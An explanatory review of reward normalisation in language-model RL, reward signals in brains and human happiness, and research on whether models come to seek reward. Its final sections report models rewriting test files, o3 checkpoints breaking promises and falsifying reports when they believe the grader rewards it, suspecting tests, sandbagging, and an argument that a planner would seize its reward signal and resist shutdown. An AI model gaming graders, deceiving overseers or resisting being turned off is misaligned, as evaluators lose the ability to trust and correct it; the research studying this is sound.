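On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 70.9% of questions correctly on average with GRPO, 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with MRTPO. On instructions with several constraints, MRTPO's gain over GDPO was about one percentage point for one model and 0.7 points for another, and the smaller gain was about as large as the variation between runs. MRTPO changes where in an answer each reward acts, but not how much weight each reward gets relative to the others. Zhai and colleagues list several other extensions of GDPO that adjust these weights according to how much the answers in a group vary, how training is progressing or whether rewards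 conflict.

### Several tasks for one model

In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models to work with long documents on nine tasks, each with its own score. For example, an answer to a fact-finding question scored 1 or 0, while a summary was scored on its overlap with a reference summary. The researchers argue that GRPO gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, but that Dr. GRPO lets the tasks with the most variable scores dominate.

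Lv and colleagues divide the advantages in each task by a single number, calculated by squaring the σ of every question in the task, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose this number is 0.4 for multiple-choice questions and 0.05 for summaries. With Dr. GRPO, a typical good choice would have an advantage of 0.4 and a typical good summary 0.05. After the division, both would have an advantage of 1. Within a task, an evenly split question still counts for more than a lopsided one. In their measurements, the average size of the advantages varied across tasks by 54% of the mean with Dr. GRPO, 34% with GRPO and 18% with their method.

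A second step then weights questions by difficulty again, this time deliberately. The program estimates the pass rate p of each question and computes w = exp(0.5 − p). It multiplies positive advantages by w and divides negative ones by it. At a pass rate of 10%, successes count 1.49 times as much and failures 0.67 times as much. At 90%, successes count 0.67 times as much and failures 1.49 times as much.

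With both steps, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for GRPO on the same data and 53.0 before training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data. The small gain over GRPO depended on a setting that controls how the program estimates difficulty. At two of the four values tested, the averages were 61.3 and 61.5, below plain GRPO.

Even with equalised advantages, each task influences training in proportion to its number of examples, because the program draws questions at random from the whole dataset. The dataset has 7,908 exact-match examples and 120 summarisation examples, so the exact-match task has about 66 times the influence of summarisation. Lv and colleagues describe the four largest tasks as fundamental, which is a judgement about importance, but the smallest tasks are small because good source material was scarce.

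Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, normalise the scores before GRPO does. They trained a model to interpret medical videos from several datasets. On the task of locating surgical instruments, the median score was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. They turn a raw score x into a reward with a logistic function:

r(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − median)/IQR))

The median and the interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the scores) come from the model's results before reinforcement learning. On every dataset, a median score receives a reward of 0.5, and a score half an IQR above the median receives 0.82. If the IQR is 0.2 on the easier dataset and 0.08 on the harder one, improving from 0.12 to 0.16 on the harder dataset raises the reward as much as improving from 0.5 to 0.6 on the easier one.

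Su and colleagues call this "median fairness", and say that raw scores would favour easy datasets, which produce higher rewards. But their program then applies GRPO, which removes differences in level and scale anyway. Raw scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on one dataset and 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 on another both give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. After this step, the logistic function can make a difference only through its curve and its effect on how the program combines a score with other rewards.

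Even so, without normalisation, the experiment's score for locating instruments fell from 0.202 to 0.010, and accuracy on a surgical safety check that wasn't part of the reinforcement learning fell from 89.6% to 2.0%. Scores for describing part of an image did not fall. The paper's explanation for the collapse doesn't fit its own formula. The penalty for a badly formatted answer, which multiplies the score, may explain it instead. If every answer has a raw score of 0, the penalty has no effect, whereas the logistic function always gives a reward above 0, which the penalty can reduce.

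### Training results and worth

The methods equalise different quantities, and each leaves something else to determine what counts for more.

| Method | What it equalises | What then counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The spread of rewards within each question | Results that are rare for that question |
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing beyond the mean | Questions and tasks with widely spread rewards |
| GDPO | The spread of each reward within each question | Requirements that few or nearly all answers in the group meet |
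| GoLongRL | The average spread within each task | Tasks with more examples, and rare results on hard or easy questions |
| MedGRPO | The starting model's median and middle range on each dataset, then the spread within each question | Results that are rare for that question |

None of these papers bases its weighting on how much the tasks are worth. Liu, Dong and colleagues assume in most of their experiments that the objectives are equally important. When they set a priority, they judge the result by accuracy and length. To justify their division, Lv and colleagues cite the more even advantages it produces and a plain average over six benchmarks. In *MedGRPO*, fairness means treating datasets equally, and the paper does not address whether errors on some of them would harm patients more. Its four tasks for reinforcement learning were chosen because they covered different time scales.

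Within a single task, Su and colleagues do justify the reward by how valuable a description is. Standard similarity measures treat "the tool grasps tissue" and "the grasper dissects the cystic duct" as close, although the difference matters to a surgeon. They therefore had a language model compare each description with a reference on five clinical points, including the instrument, the anatomy and the action. This changes which descriptions earn more than others, and GRPO preserves that order, whereas it would have cancelled out a larger reward for the whole task.

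Training results are a reasonable guide when nobody knows how the tasks compare in worth, and that comparison matters less when a method improves all of them. But a problem can provide a good learning signal without being relevant to what the developers want. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) distinguish a problem's "productivity", how much a model's attempts at it vary in reward, from its "utility", its relevance to the final evaluation. They found that choosing problems by difficulty alone was not enough for good results on the evaluation, so they built a version of their method that favours problems related to it. Developers who use that version have to say what they are training for, though the method takes the evaluation as given.

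## Reward signals and experienced value in people and animals

People and animals also learn from rewards. Researchers can test their preferences separately by offering them new choices, and can ask people how happy they feel. The results help show whether the signals that drive learning measure what a learner prefers or enjoys.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after a monkey received a drop of fruit juice. The monkeys then learned to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. After several days of training, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come,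 their firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

Schultz and colleagues explained this pattern with the temporal difference error, which has the same form as the correction in Q-learning:

δ = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment)

V is the forecast of future reward. In the table, a drop of juice has a reward of 1, γ is 1, and the light comes on without warning.

| | Error at the light | Error when juice arrives or is due |
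|---|---|---|
| Untrained, unexpected juice | no light | 1 |
| Trained, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Trained, no juice | 1 | −1 |

A trained monkey still reaches for the lever to get juice, even though its dopamine neurons no longer fire a burst when the juice arrives. The missing burst shows only that the juice came as expected. The bursts also did not differ between juice and a small piece of apple.

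### Disputes over what dopamine teaches

Newer experiments suggest that dopamine may signal something broader than errors in predicted reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. If these bursts of activity were reward prediction errors, the cues before them should have become valuable to the rats. Instead, the rats learned which event followed each cue, even when that event had no value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) also concludes that dopamine is critical for learning about events that involve no reward.

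The timing of dopamine responses also challenges the standard model, which predicts that the burst at the cue and the dip after a missing reward should develop together, or that the dip may come first. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the response to the cue appeared after about 25 trials without reward, and the dip after about 107 such trials. This delay fits a rival theory called ANCCR, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to the cues that came before it. Under this theory, a missing reward means nothing to them until they have learned the link well enough. The paper notes that a modified prediction-error model might also explain the delay.

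Supporters of prediction errors also have evidence. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving extra rewards. Those given without a cue weakened it more than those that followed a different cue. They argued that this favours forward prediction over ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat the two cues as alike, so that a reward after either one helps to preserve the link. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), mice chose between two options in a task whose hidden state switched at random. Their dopamine release best matched prediction errors calculated using what the mice probably believed about the hidden state.

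The two theories differ on what animals learn with dopamine's help and in what order. In both, dopamine helps an animal learn how events are connected, and neither describes it as a running total of how well things are going for the animal.

### Wanting and liking

*Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) separates the role of reward in learning from its role in emotion, which is difficult to study in animals. Researchers long thought that dopamine produces pleasure, a natural conclusion given that rats press bars to stimulate brain pathways associated with dopamine. Schultz and colleagues note that the rats often choose this stimulation over food and sex.

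The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. *On the physiology of jouissance* describes how researchers can measure the two separately in rats. They measure liking by the rat's facial reactions to a taste, and wanting by how hard it will work for a reward.

*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) reviews experiments that change dopamine levels. Rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, while rats with less make less effort. Neither change reliably affects their facial reactions to sweetness. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge traces liking to a network of small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain, and wanting to the much larger dopamine system. He suggests this difference in size may be one reason people have intense desires more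 often than intense pleasures.

A rat's face is indirect evidence of pleasure, but raising dopamine is not enough to make people feel pleasure either. In addiction, the most prominent case, people can crave a drug long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, even when they recognise that it harms them, according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*. How hard someone works for a reward is therefore an unreliable measure of how much they enjoy it.

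### Learning with large and small stakes

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn about symbols that came in four fixed pairs. In two pairs, people could win money, €1 in one pair and 10 cents in the other. The better symbol paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. In the other two pairs, people could lose the same amounts, and the better symbol lost money 25% of the time and the worse one 75%. Afterwards, people chose between symbols from all the pairs, without seeing the results.

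Over the whole test, people picked the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the choices that included it. They picked the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents on average, in 41% of the choices that included it. When the two appeared together, people also tended to prefer the 10-cent symbol.

Even if €1 feels less than ten times as good as 10 cents, that cannot explain all of these choices. If it felt less than three times as good, a 75% chance of 10 cents would be more attractive than a 25% chance of €1. But people also favoured the better symbol from the 10-cent losing pair, which could never win anything, over the worse symbol from the 10-cent winning pair, which could never lose, and nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose that way.

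Bavard and colleagues found that a mixture of two signals explained the choices best:

learning signal = ω × relative outcome + (1 − ω) × amount in euros

The relative outcome is 1 for the better result in a pair and 0 for the worse, whatever the stakes. The average ω in the final test was 0.5, so the better 10-cent symbol scores 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.41 and the worse €1 symbol scores 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. The 10-cent symbol scores higher whenever ω is above about 0.26.

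People with a higher ω did better in the 10-cent pairs while learning, but chose the more valuable symbol less often in the final test. They also tended to know more about how the experimenters had paired the symbols, so inattention does not seem to explain the effect.

In 2021, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri tested 800 people with stakes of 10 points and 1 point. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, describe and reanalyse the results. In this version the relative outcome comes from range adaptation, which rescales each result by the lowest and highest results available in its context:

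(result − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A win therefore counts as 1 in both kinds of pair. The table shows the most revealing choice in the final test.

| | 75% chance of 1 point | 25% chance of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Position in its original pair | best | worst |
| Average points | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Average after range adaptation | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Share of choices | 58% | 42% |

Range adaptation helped people while they were learning. The two symbols differed by an average of 5 points in a high-stakes pair and 0.5 points in a low-stakes pair, but people chose the better one almost equally often, 71% and 67% of the time. After rescaling, the difference is 0.5 in both pairs. As with PopArt's rescaling of games, learning becomes easier within each context, but the learner loses information about how much a point in one context is worth in another.

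LNC2, the Paris laboratory that ran the experiments, suggests that the trade may be worthwhile because the brain doesn't know what its next task will be. A quick sense of "win" or "lose" improves decisions now, which can make up for some bad choices later. In *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022) also interpret such effects as rational.

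The effect occurs in people from different cultures and in monkeys. A project summary published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that range adaptation was consistent across eleven countries, while risk aversion varied with culture. *Partial adaptation to the value range* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) recounts that in macaques, neurons that encode the value of offered goods respond less steeply when the range of values is wider.

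### A reward for reaching the goal

Molinaro and Collins suggest instead that people give themselves an internal reward for reaching their goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option available. The learning signal then combines the points with this internal reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In most earlier experiments, this explanation predicts nearly the same choices as range adaptation, so they designed an experiment in which the predictions differ.

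Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low, a middle and a high symbol, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. People saw each full set 20 times. They also saw the first set's middle symbol paired with the low one 20 times, and the second set's middle symbol paired with the high one 20 times. The first middle symbol was therefore the best choice in 20 of its 40 appearances, while the second never was.

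Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5, so it predicts that people will have no preference. But people who had to choose between them picked the first one 76% of the time. A second group of 55 people gave the same result.

Range adaptation could still explain the preference if people treated each pair as a separate context, because the first middle symbol would then be at the top of its range in the pairs and the second would be at the bottom. To make this less likely, Molinaro and Collins ran a control experiment with another 50 people. The third symbol and its points stayed on the screen even when people couldn't choose it, and the preference remained.

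The evidence from the earlier experiments is more mixed. In the data from 800 people, the goal model fitted best for 34% and range adaptation for 19%, with the rest divided among other models. In the data from 2018, range adaptation did slightly better.

The goal model makes the choices look less irrational, because someone who enjoys succeeding may reasonably prefer a symbol that brings success. But people in the new experiment also rated the first middle symbol at about 56 out of 100 and the second at 39, although both had given about 50 points. The internal reward seems to have distorted their estimates of the symbols' value, which enjoyment of success alone would not explain.

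### Happiness and expectations

People's choices reveal their preferences, but not how they feel. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) studied people's happiness while they played a game with uncertain rewards. Recent expectations and prediction errors explained a person's momentary happiness, but the total they had earned so far did not. The result held in a larger test with 18,420 people, and a preregistered study in 2021 mostly confirmed it, according to FORRT's record of replications.

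*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) writes out the equation. For a series of gambles, without its terms for guaranteed payments and gradual drift, it is

happiness = β₀ + β₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + β₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ PEⱼ

EVⱼ is the expected value of gamble j, and PEⱼ is the prediction error, the amount received minus that expected value. Here γ reduces the weight of older gambles instead of discounting future rewards. The full equation explained on average between 47% and 69% of the variation in mood in four datasets.

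For example, let β₁ be 0.3 and β₂ be 0.5. The table shows how much a gamble for £10 adds to happiness just after the result.

| Chance of winning | After a win | After a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 90% | +3.2 | −1.8 | +2.7 |

People are happier to get the same £10 when it is a surprise. Expected value and prediction error add up to the amount received, so the equation can be rewritten as β₁ times the amount plus (β₂ − β₁) times the prediction error. The 2026 study found a larger weight on prediction errors than on expected values in all its gambling data. People who had expected less were therefore happier with the same result, although better odds still make people happier on average.

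Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a reward from the chance of getting it. People had to learn the chances, but could not use the sizes to predict what would happen next. Their happiness depended on how surprising it was to win or lose, but not on how the amount differed from what they had predicted. Their choices also depended on the amounts, so people could prefer a larger prize without feeling happier when they won it.

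These findings link feeling more closely to a learning signal than the work on dopamine and pleasure does. But they concern moment-to-moment mood during a game. A good salary offer can briefly disappoint someone and still leave them much better off.

### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, ask why people's satisfaction should depend on expectations and comparisons at all. Like Singh and colleagues, they separate the designer's standard, which they call objective reward, r, from the subjective reward that the agent learns from:

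w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The second term compares the result with what the agent expected from that action, and the third compares it with a fixed aspiration level ρ. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that maximized objective reward.

In one experiment, Q-learning agents had 2,500 steps on a 7×7 grid, with an objective reward of 1 for each step at the food. An agent that learned from objective reward alone collected 1,322 on average. An agent that learned only from comparing the objective reward with an aspiration level of 0.9 collected 2,097. Ordinary empty squares gave the second agent a negative reward, which encouraged it to explore, as the small penalties for hunger did in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

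When the food moved every 1,250 steps, the gap was wider, at 840 against 2,669. The ordinary agent valued the old location so highly that it stayed there long after the food had gone. An agent that used both expectations and comparisons did best, with 2,846.

To explore the link with psychology, Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's subjective reward as its momentary happiness. By this measure, the agents that did best were usually somewhat unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would get a positive reward on every empty square, so it would probably never find the food. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to the start, an agent whose aspiration was too high came to value the start so negatively that it sometimes avoided the food.

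### Reward and the welfare of artificial learners

Dubey and colleagues explore an analogy using a definition of happiness that they call very simple. There is some case for taking the analogy further, because people's moods depend on expectations and prediction errors, and many artificial learners compute similar quantities. If such a learner had good and bad experiences, which is a large assumption, its rewards would be an obvious place to look for them. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (2016), another simulation study of happiness, describes simple computational models as "obviously devoid of any phenomenality or subjectivity".

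Even with that assumption, the sign of the reward would be a poor guide. Take a Q-learner that keeps its estimates in a table, lives in a grid without end and gets 1 at the food and 0 elsewhere. Its discount factor is 0.99 and all its estimates start at 0. A second learner gets 0 at the food and −1 elsewhere, and its estimates start at −100. A reward of −1 at every step adds up to −100, so every estimate in the second table is always exactly 100 lower than in the first. With the same random choices, the two learners make the same corrections and take the same actions from the first step to the last. Yet one never gets a negative reward and the other never gets a positive one. (Dubey and colleagues' comparison agents behaved differently because their estimates still started at zero.)

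The size of the reward is no better as a measure of value. If a designer multiplies all the rewards and starting estimates by 100, a learner of this kind that explores at a fixed rate behaves as before, and it would be strange if its life had become a hundred times better or worse.

Two systems can behave alike and still have different experiences, so identical behaviour does not prove equal welfare. But this is no reason to treat zero reward, which designers usually choose for convenience, as the point where a life becomes good or bad. With people, researchers can check a proposed measure against what people say about how they feel.

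The sign of the reward does matter to behaviour if the agent can end the task and get zero from then on. Away from the food, the second learner's best policy is to leave at once, while the first learner has reason to stay and search. A preference for leaving would be better evidence than the reward alone of how the agent's situation compares with the alternative. But the preference would still be closer to wanting than to liking, and the designer could create or remove it by adding a constant to the reward.

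Prediction errors are a more promising candidate because they are the same for both learners, although they also grow a hundredfold when the designer multiplies the rewards by a hundred. But they shrink towards zero as a learner comes to know a stable environment, so a learner that finds food at every step and expects it has the same prediction error as one that never finds food and has stopped expecting any.

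## Whether trained models come to pursue reward

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of trash it puts in a can, and a counter on the can sends the reward. The robot learns from experience what its reward depends on, then plans to get as much reward as possible. The reward could depend on the trash or on the counter's signal, and both explanations fit everything the robot has seen. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently capable planner of this kind would think of both explanations and test them, for instance by setting off the counter without putting in any trash.

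The test is worth making even if the planner considers the second explanation unlikely. If it gives that explanation a 5% probability, testing means giving up one piece of trash, and controlling the counter would bring 1,000 in extra reward, the expected gain is 0.05 × 1,000 − 1 = 49. The test would succeed, because the counter does send the reward. The planner's best plan is then to keep the signal on and stop people from turning it off.

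This is the strongest argument that a capable learner will take reward as its goal, but it starts from a system built to maximise predicted reward. Turner exempted such planners when he argued that reward only reinforces. The policy gradient methods that train most language models do not build in this aim, so the argument applies to language models only if training happens to produce something similar.

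### A habit that pays in many tasks

Training might do so because asking what the grader rewards is useful in almost any task, while skill at one task may be useful only there. *Physics of RL*, an essay published in March 2026, turns this idea into a toy model. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into two kinds. With probability p, the language model reasons about what earns reward and acts on that, for an expected reward of s. Otherwise it relies on what it has learned about the particular task, for an expected reward of l. Its overall expected reward is

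p × s + (1 − p) × l

Training changes p, s and l together. The push on p, measured on the scale of θ in the earlier two-action example, is proportional to

p(1 − p)(s − l)

This push is weak while reward-seeking is rare, because training can only reinforce what the model tries. The push on the local skill l is proportional to (1 − p) × l(1 − l) and is strong from the start. If l overtakes s, the push on p reverses and reward-seeking declines. With a single task, reward-seeking therefore becomes dominant only if it has an advantage that local skill is slow to close, or if the model gets better at reward-seeking unusually fast.

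Training on more tasks changes this if the habit carries over between tasks. Suppose s is 0.6, l is 0.4, the habit transfers fully, and local skills do not transfer at all. The table shows the push on each in one round of training on all the tasks.

| | 1 task | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, if p starts at 1% | 0.002 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Reward-seeking, if p starts at 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
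| Local skill in each task | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A behavior that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many tasks to get the same reinforcement. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern over full training runs. On logarithmic scales, the number of tasks at which reward-seeking takes over falls in roughly a straight line as its starting probability rises. Simulations with up to 10,000 non-identical tasks gave qualitatively the same result.

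The result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. It also assumes that both kinds of attempt can eventually earn full reward, that getting better at one doesn't help with the other, and that the effects of different tasks simply add up. The model must also be able to work out what the grader rewards, and training must not penalise the extra reasoning this takes.

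One reader of the essay pointed out that the toy model leaves out the drawbacks of reward-seeking. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skill, a learner might do better to improve that skill directly. Another noted that arithmetic also helps in many tasks, so usefulness across tasks doesn't single out reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* itself advises against taking the details seriously. It proposes experiments that set the advantage and starting probability of reward-seeking in a small language model and check whether training follows the predicted course.

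Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers motives that earn the same reward. Suppose a model completes a task out of a wish to help in 4% of its attempts, completes it out of a wish for reward in 2%, and fails in the rest. Success earns 1 and failure 0. Both motives have an advantage of 0.94, but training reinforces the first twice as strongly because the model acts on it twice as often. The first motive's lead keeps growing, and with exact updates it eventually dominates. If the starting shares were swapped, the wish for reward would dominate instead, and the rewards recorded during training would be exactly the same.

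If the rewards differ, the starting point matters less in the long run. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always earns full reward. When cheating was rare enough at first, the simulated model learned honest work, but with enough further training it switched to cheating. Real graders usually have some faults that only a reward-seeker would look for, which favours reward-seeking. But the toy models don't show whether real training runs are long or varied enough for this to matter.

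### Seeking reward and gaming a specification

Much of the evidence people cite for reward-seeking is about specification gaming, in which a model earns high reward through a solution the designer didn't intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned always to skip difficult software tests. It can do this out of habit, without any thought of a grader, but a reward-seeker may behave very well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

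In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, a reader imagined an assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise, which is specification gaming, or offer sensible advice. The essay's reply was that even offering sensible advice is consistent with reward-seeking, since an assistant that thinks about its grader may conclude that the grader wants such advice.

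A model that seeks reward may also differ in why it does so. It may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may want approval because scoring well lets it avoid being modified and pursue some other aim later. Both kinds do what they think the grader rewards while the grader has power over them. Once the grader loses that power, the second kind no longer has a reason to please it. Neither kind is necessarily a "reward optimizer" in Turner's sense, since it might not give up a finished task to get reward.

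### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to please its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A "grader" can also be an evaluator that scores a finished model or a monitor that watches it in use.

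Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because capable models may suspect a test. In one such trial, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, that describe a world where the grader has a certain preference. The documents never show AI models acting on that preference, because a model might then simply copy what it had read.

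The researchers first tried changing a model's belief about one party at a time, but this failed. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code. The model concluded that OpenAI's leadership must support European law, and wrote list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing, and act on it for the users' sake.

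The solution was to put two parties in conflict. One copy of a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and calculate

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates and cancels out of the gap. The gap is negative for a model that favours the users and zero for one that ignores both the grader and the users.

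The researchers compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European regulation, which they expected to matter least. They also compared these other parties with one another. Besides comprehensions, they tested two other style choices: whether code uses single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops when it meets one. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents. When averaging over several features, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, so a rise from 1% to 9% counts about as much as one from 50% to 91%, since both multiply the odds by about ten.

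To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version showed large gaps in favour of the party it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points between grader and users on comprehensions.

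The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear. On the other three sets of tasks, its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learned its new aim least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is therefore more trustworthy than the sign of a single gap. The documents about one party may also be more convincing than those about another, but that bias would be the same for both versions.

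### o3 before safety training

The main experiment studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during its capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers took four checkpoints from this training and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, to cover every pair of parties, every feature and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over these tasks, the gap between the grader and each other party grew during training. The gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, and weaker and less certain on two of the other sets. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints merely absorbed the documents better, or reasoned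 for longer and so had more chances to recall them, but found that neither explained the rise.

A model might follow the grader on something as minor as quotation marks but refuse to on something important, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. A model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it cannot finish its programming task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

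| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finished tasks, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finished tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it gave up, so it should make the promise and break it. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, but each rate in the table comes from about 300 attempts. In a second test, where a model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

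The late checkpoint already broke promises close to 87% of the time before it read the documents, so the documents did not teach it to. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, even though the documents said that leadership preferred a finished task. An observer who saw only the second copy would have thought the model honest. Reward-seeking is dangerous in practice because a safety test can't distinguish an honest model from one that believes the test rewards honesty, and further training against dishonesty may only correct the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

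At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the many pages about honesty made it more prominent in the model's reasoning, regardless of who was described as caring about it. Since both sets discuss honesty, this effect should mostly cancel out when the two copies are compared.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, and OpenAI gave the released o3 safety training that these checkpoints lacked. The tasks were mostly short programming problems, unlike the long projects companies now use AI for. The researchers instilled the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on artificial documents, and made no broad check of whether this changed anything else. They also compared only a few parties. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, might have had more influence than the grader.

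### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with a faulty set-up, and both learned to pass by rewriting the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in the trained models and the originals. On comprehensions, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

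The documents did not mention test files, so a model that had only learned to rewrite test files would have had no reason to change its programming style. Training on specification gaming seems to have made gpt-oss-120b, at least, more generally concerned with what the grader rewards. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi did. The comparison is rough, though, because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company.

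One attempt to find the same effect in another model has failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a researcher writing as vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, which would fit the toy model. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that they needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and that a null result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't have their intended effect. For now, the rise seen in o3 can't be assumed to occur in other models.

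### Reasoning about graders

Models sometimes write about graders in their chain of thought, the reasoning text they produce before an answer. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, follows such reasoning through the same part of o3's training. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character does. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that the scenario does not mention, such as hidden tests that might run after it submits its work.

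Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and ability. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout, so a model can evidently come to think more about the grader without frequent success at cheating to reinforce the habit.

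Metagaming is weaker evidence than the grader gap, since a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. In one test, the model answered a survey about how much power it wanted and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board. Over training, it reasoned more and more about what would earn reward, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. Its written reasoning often did not reveal why it acted as it did.

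The released o3 had also had alignment training, with very different results from one test to another.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reports to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose so as not to lose abilities | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

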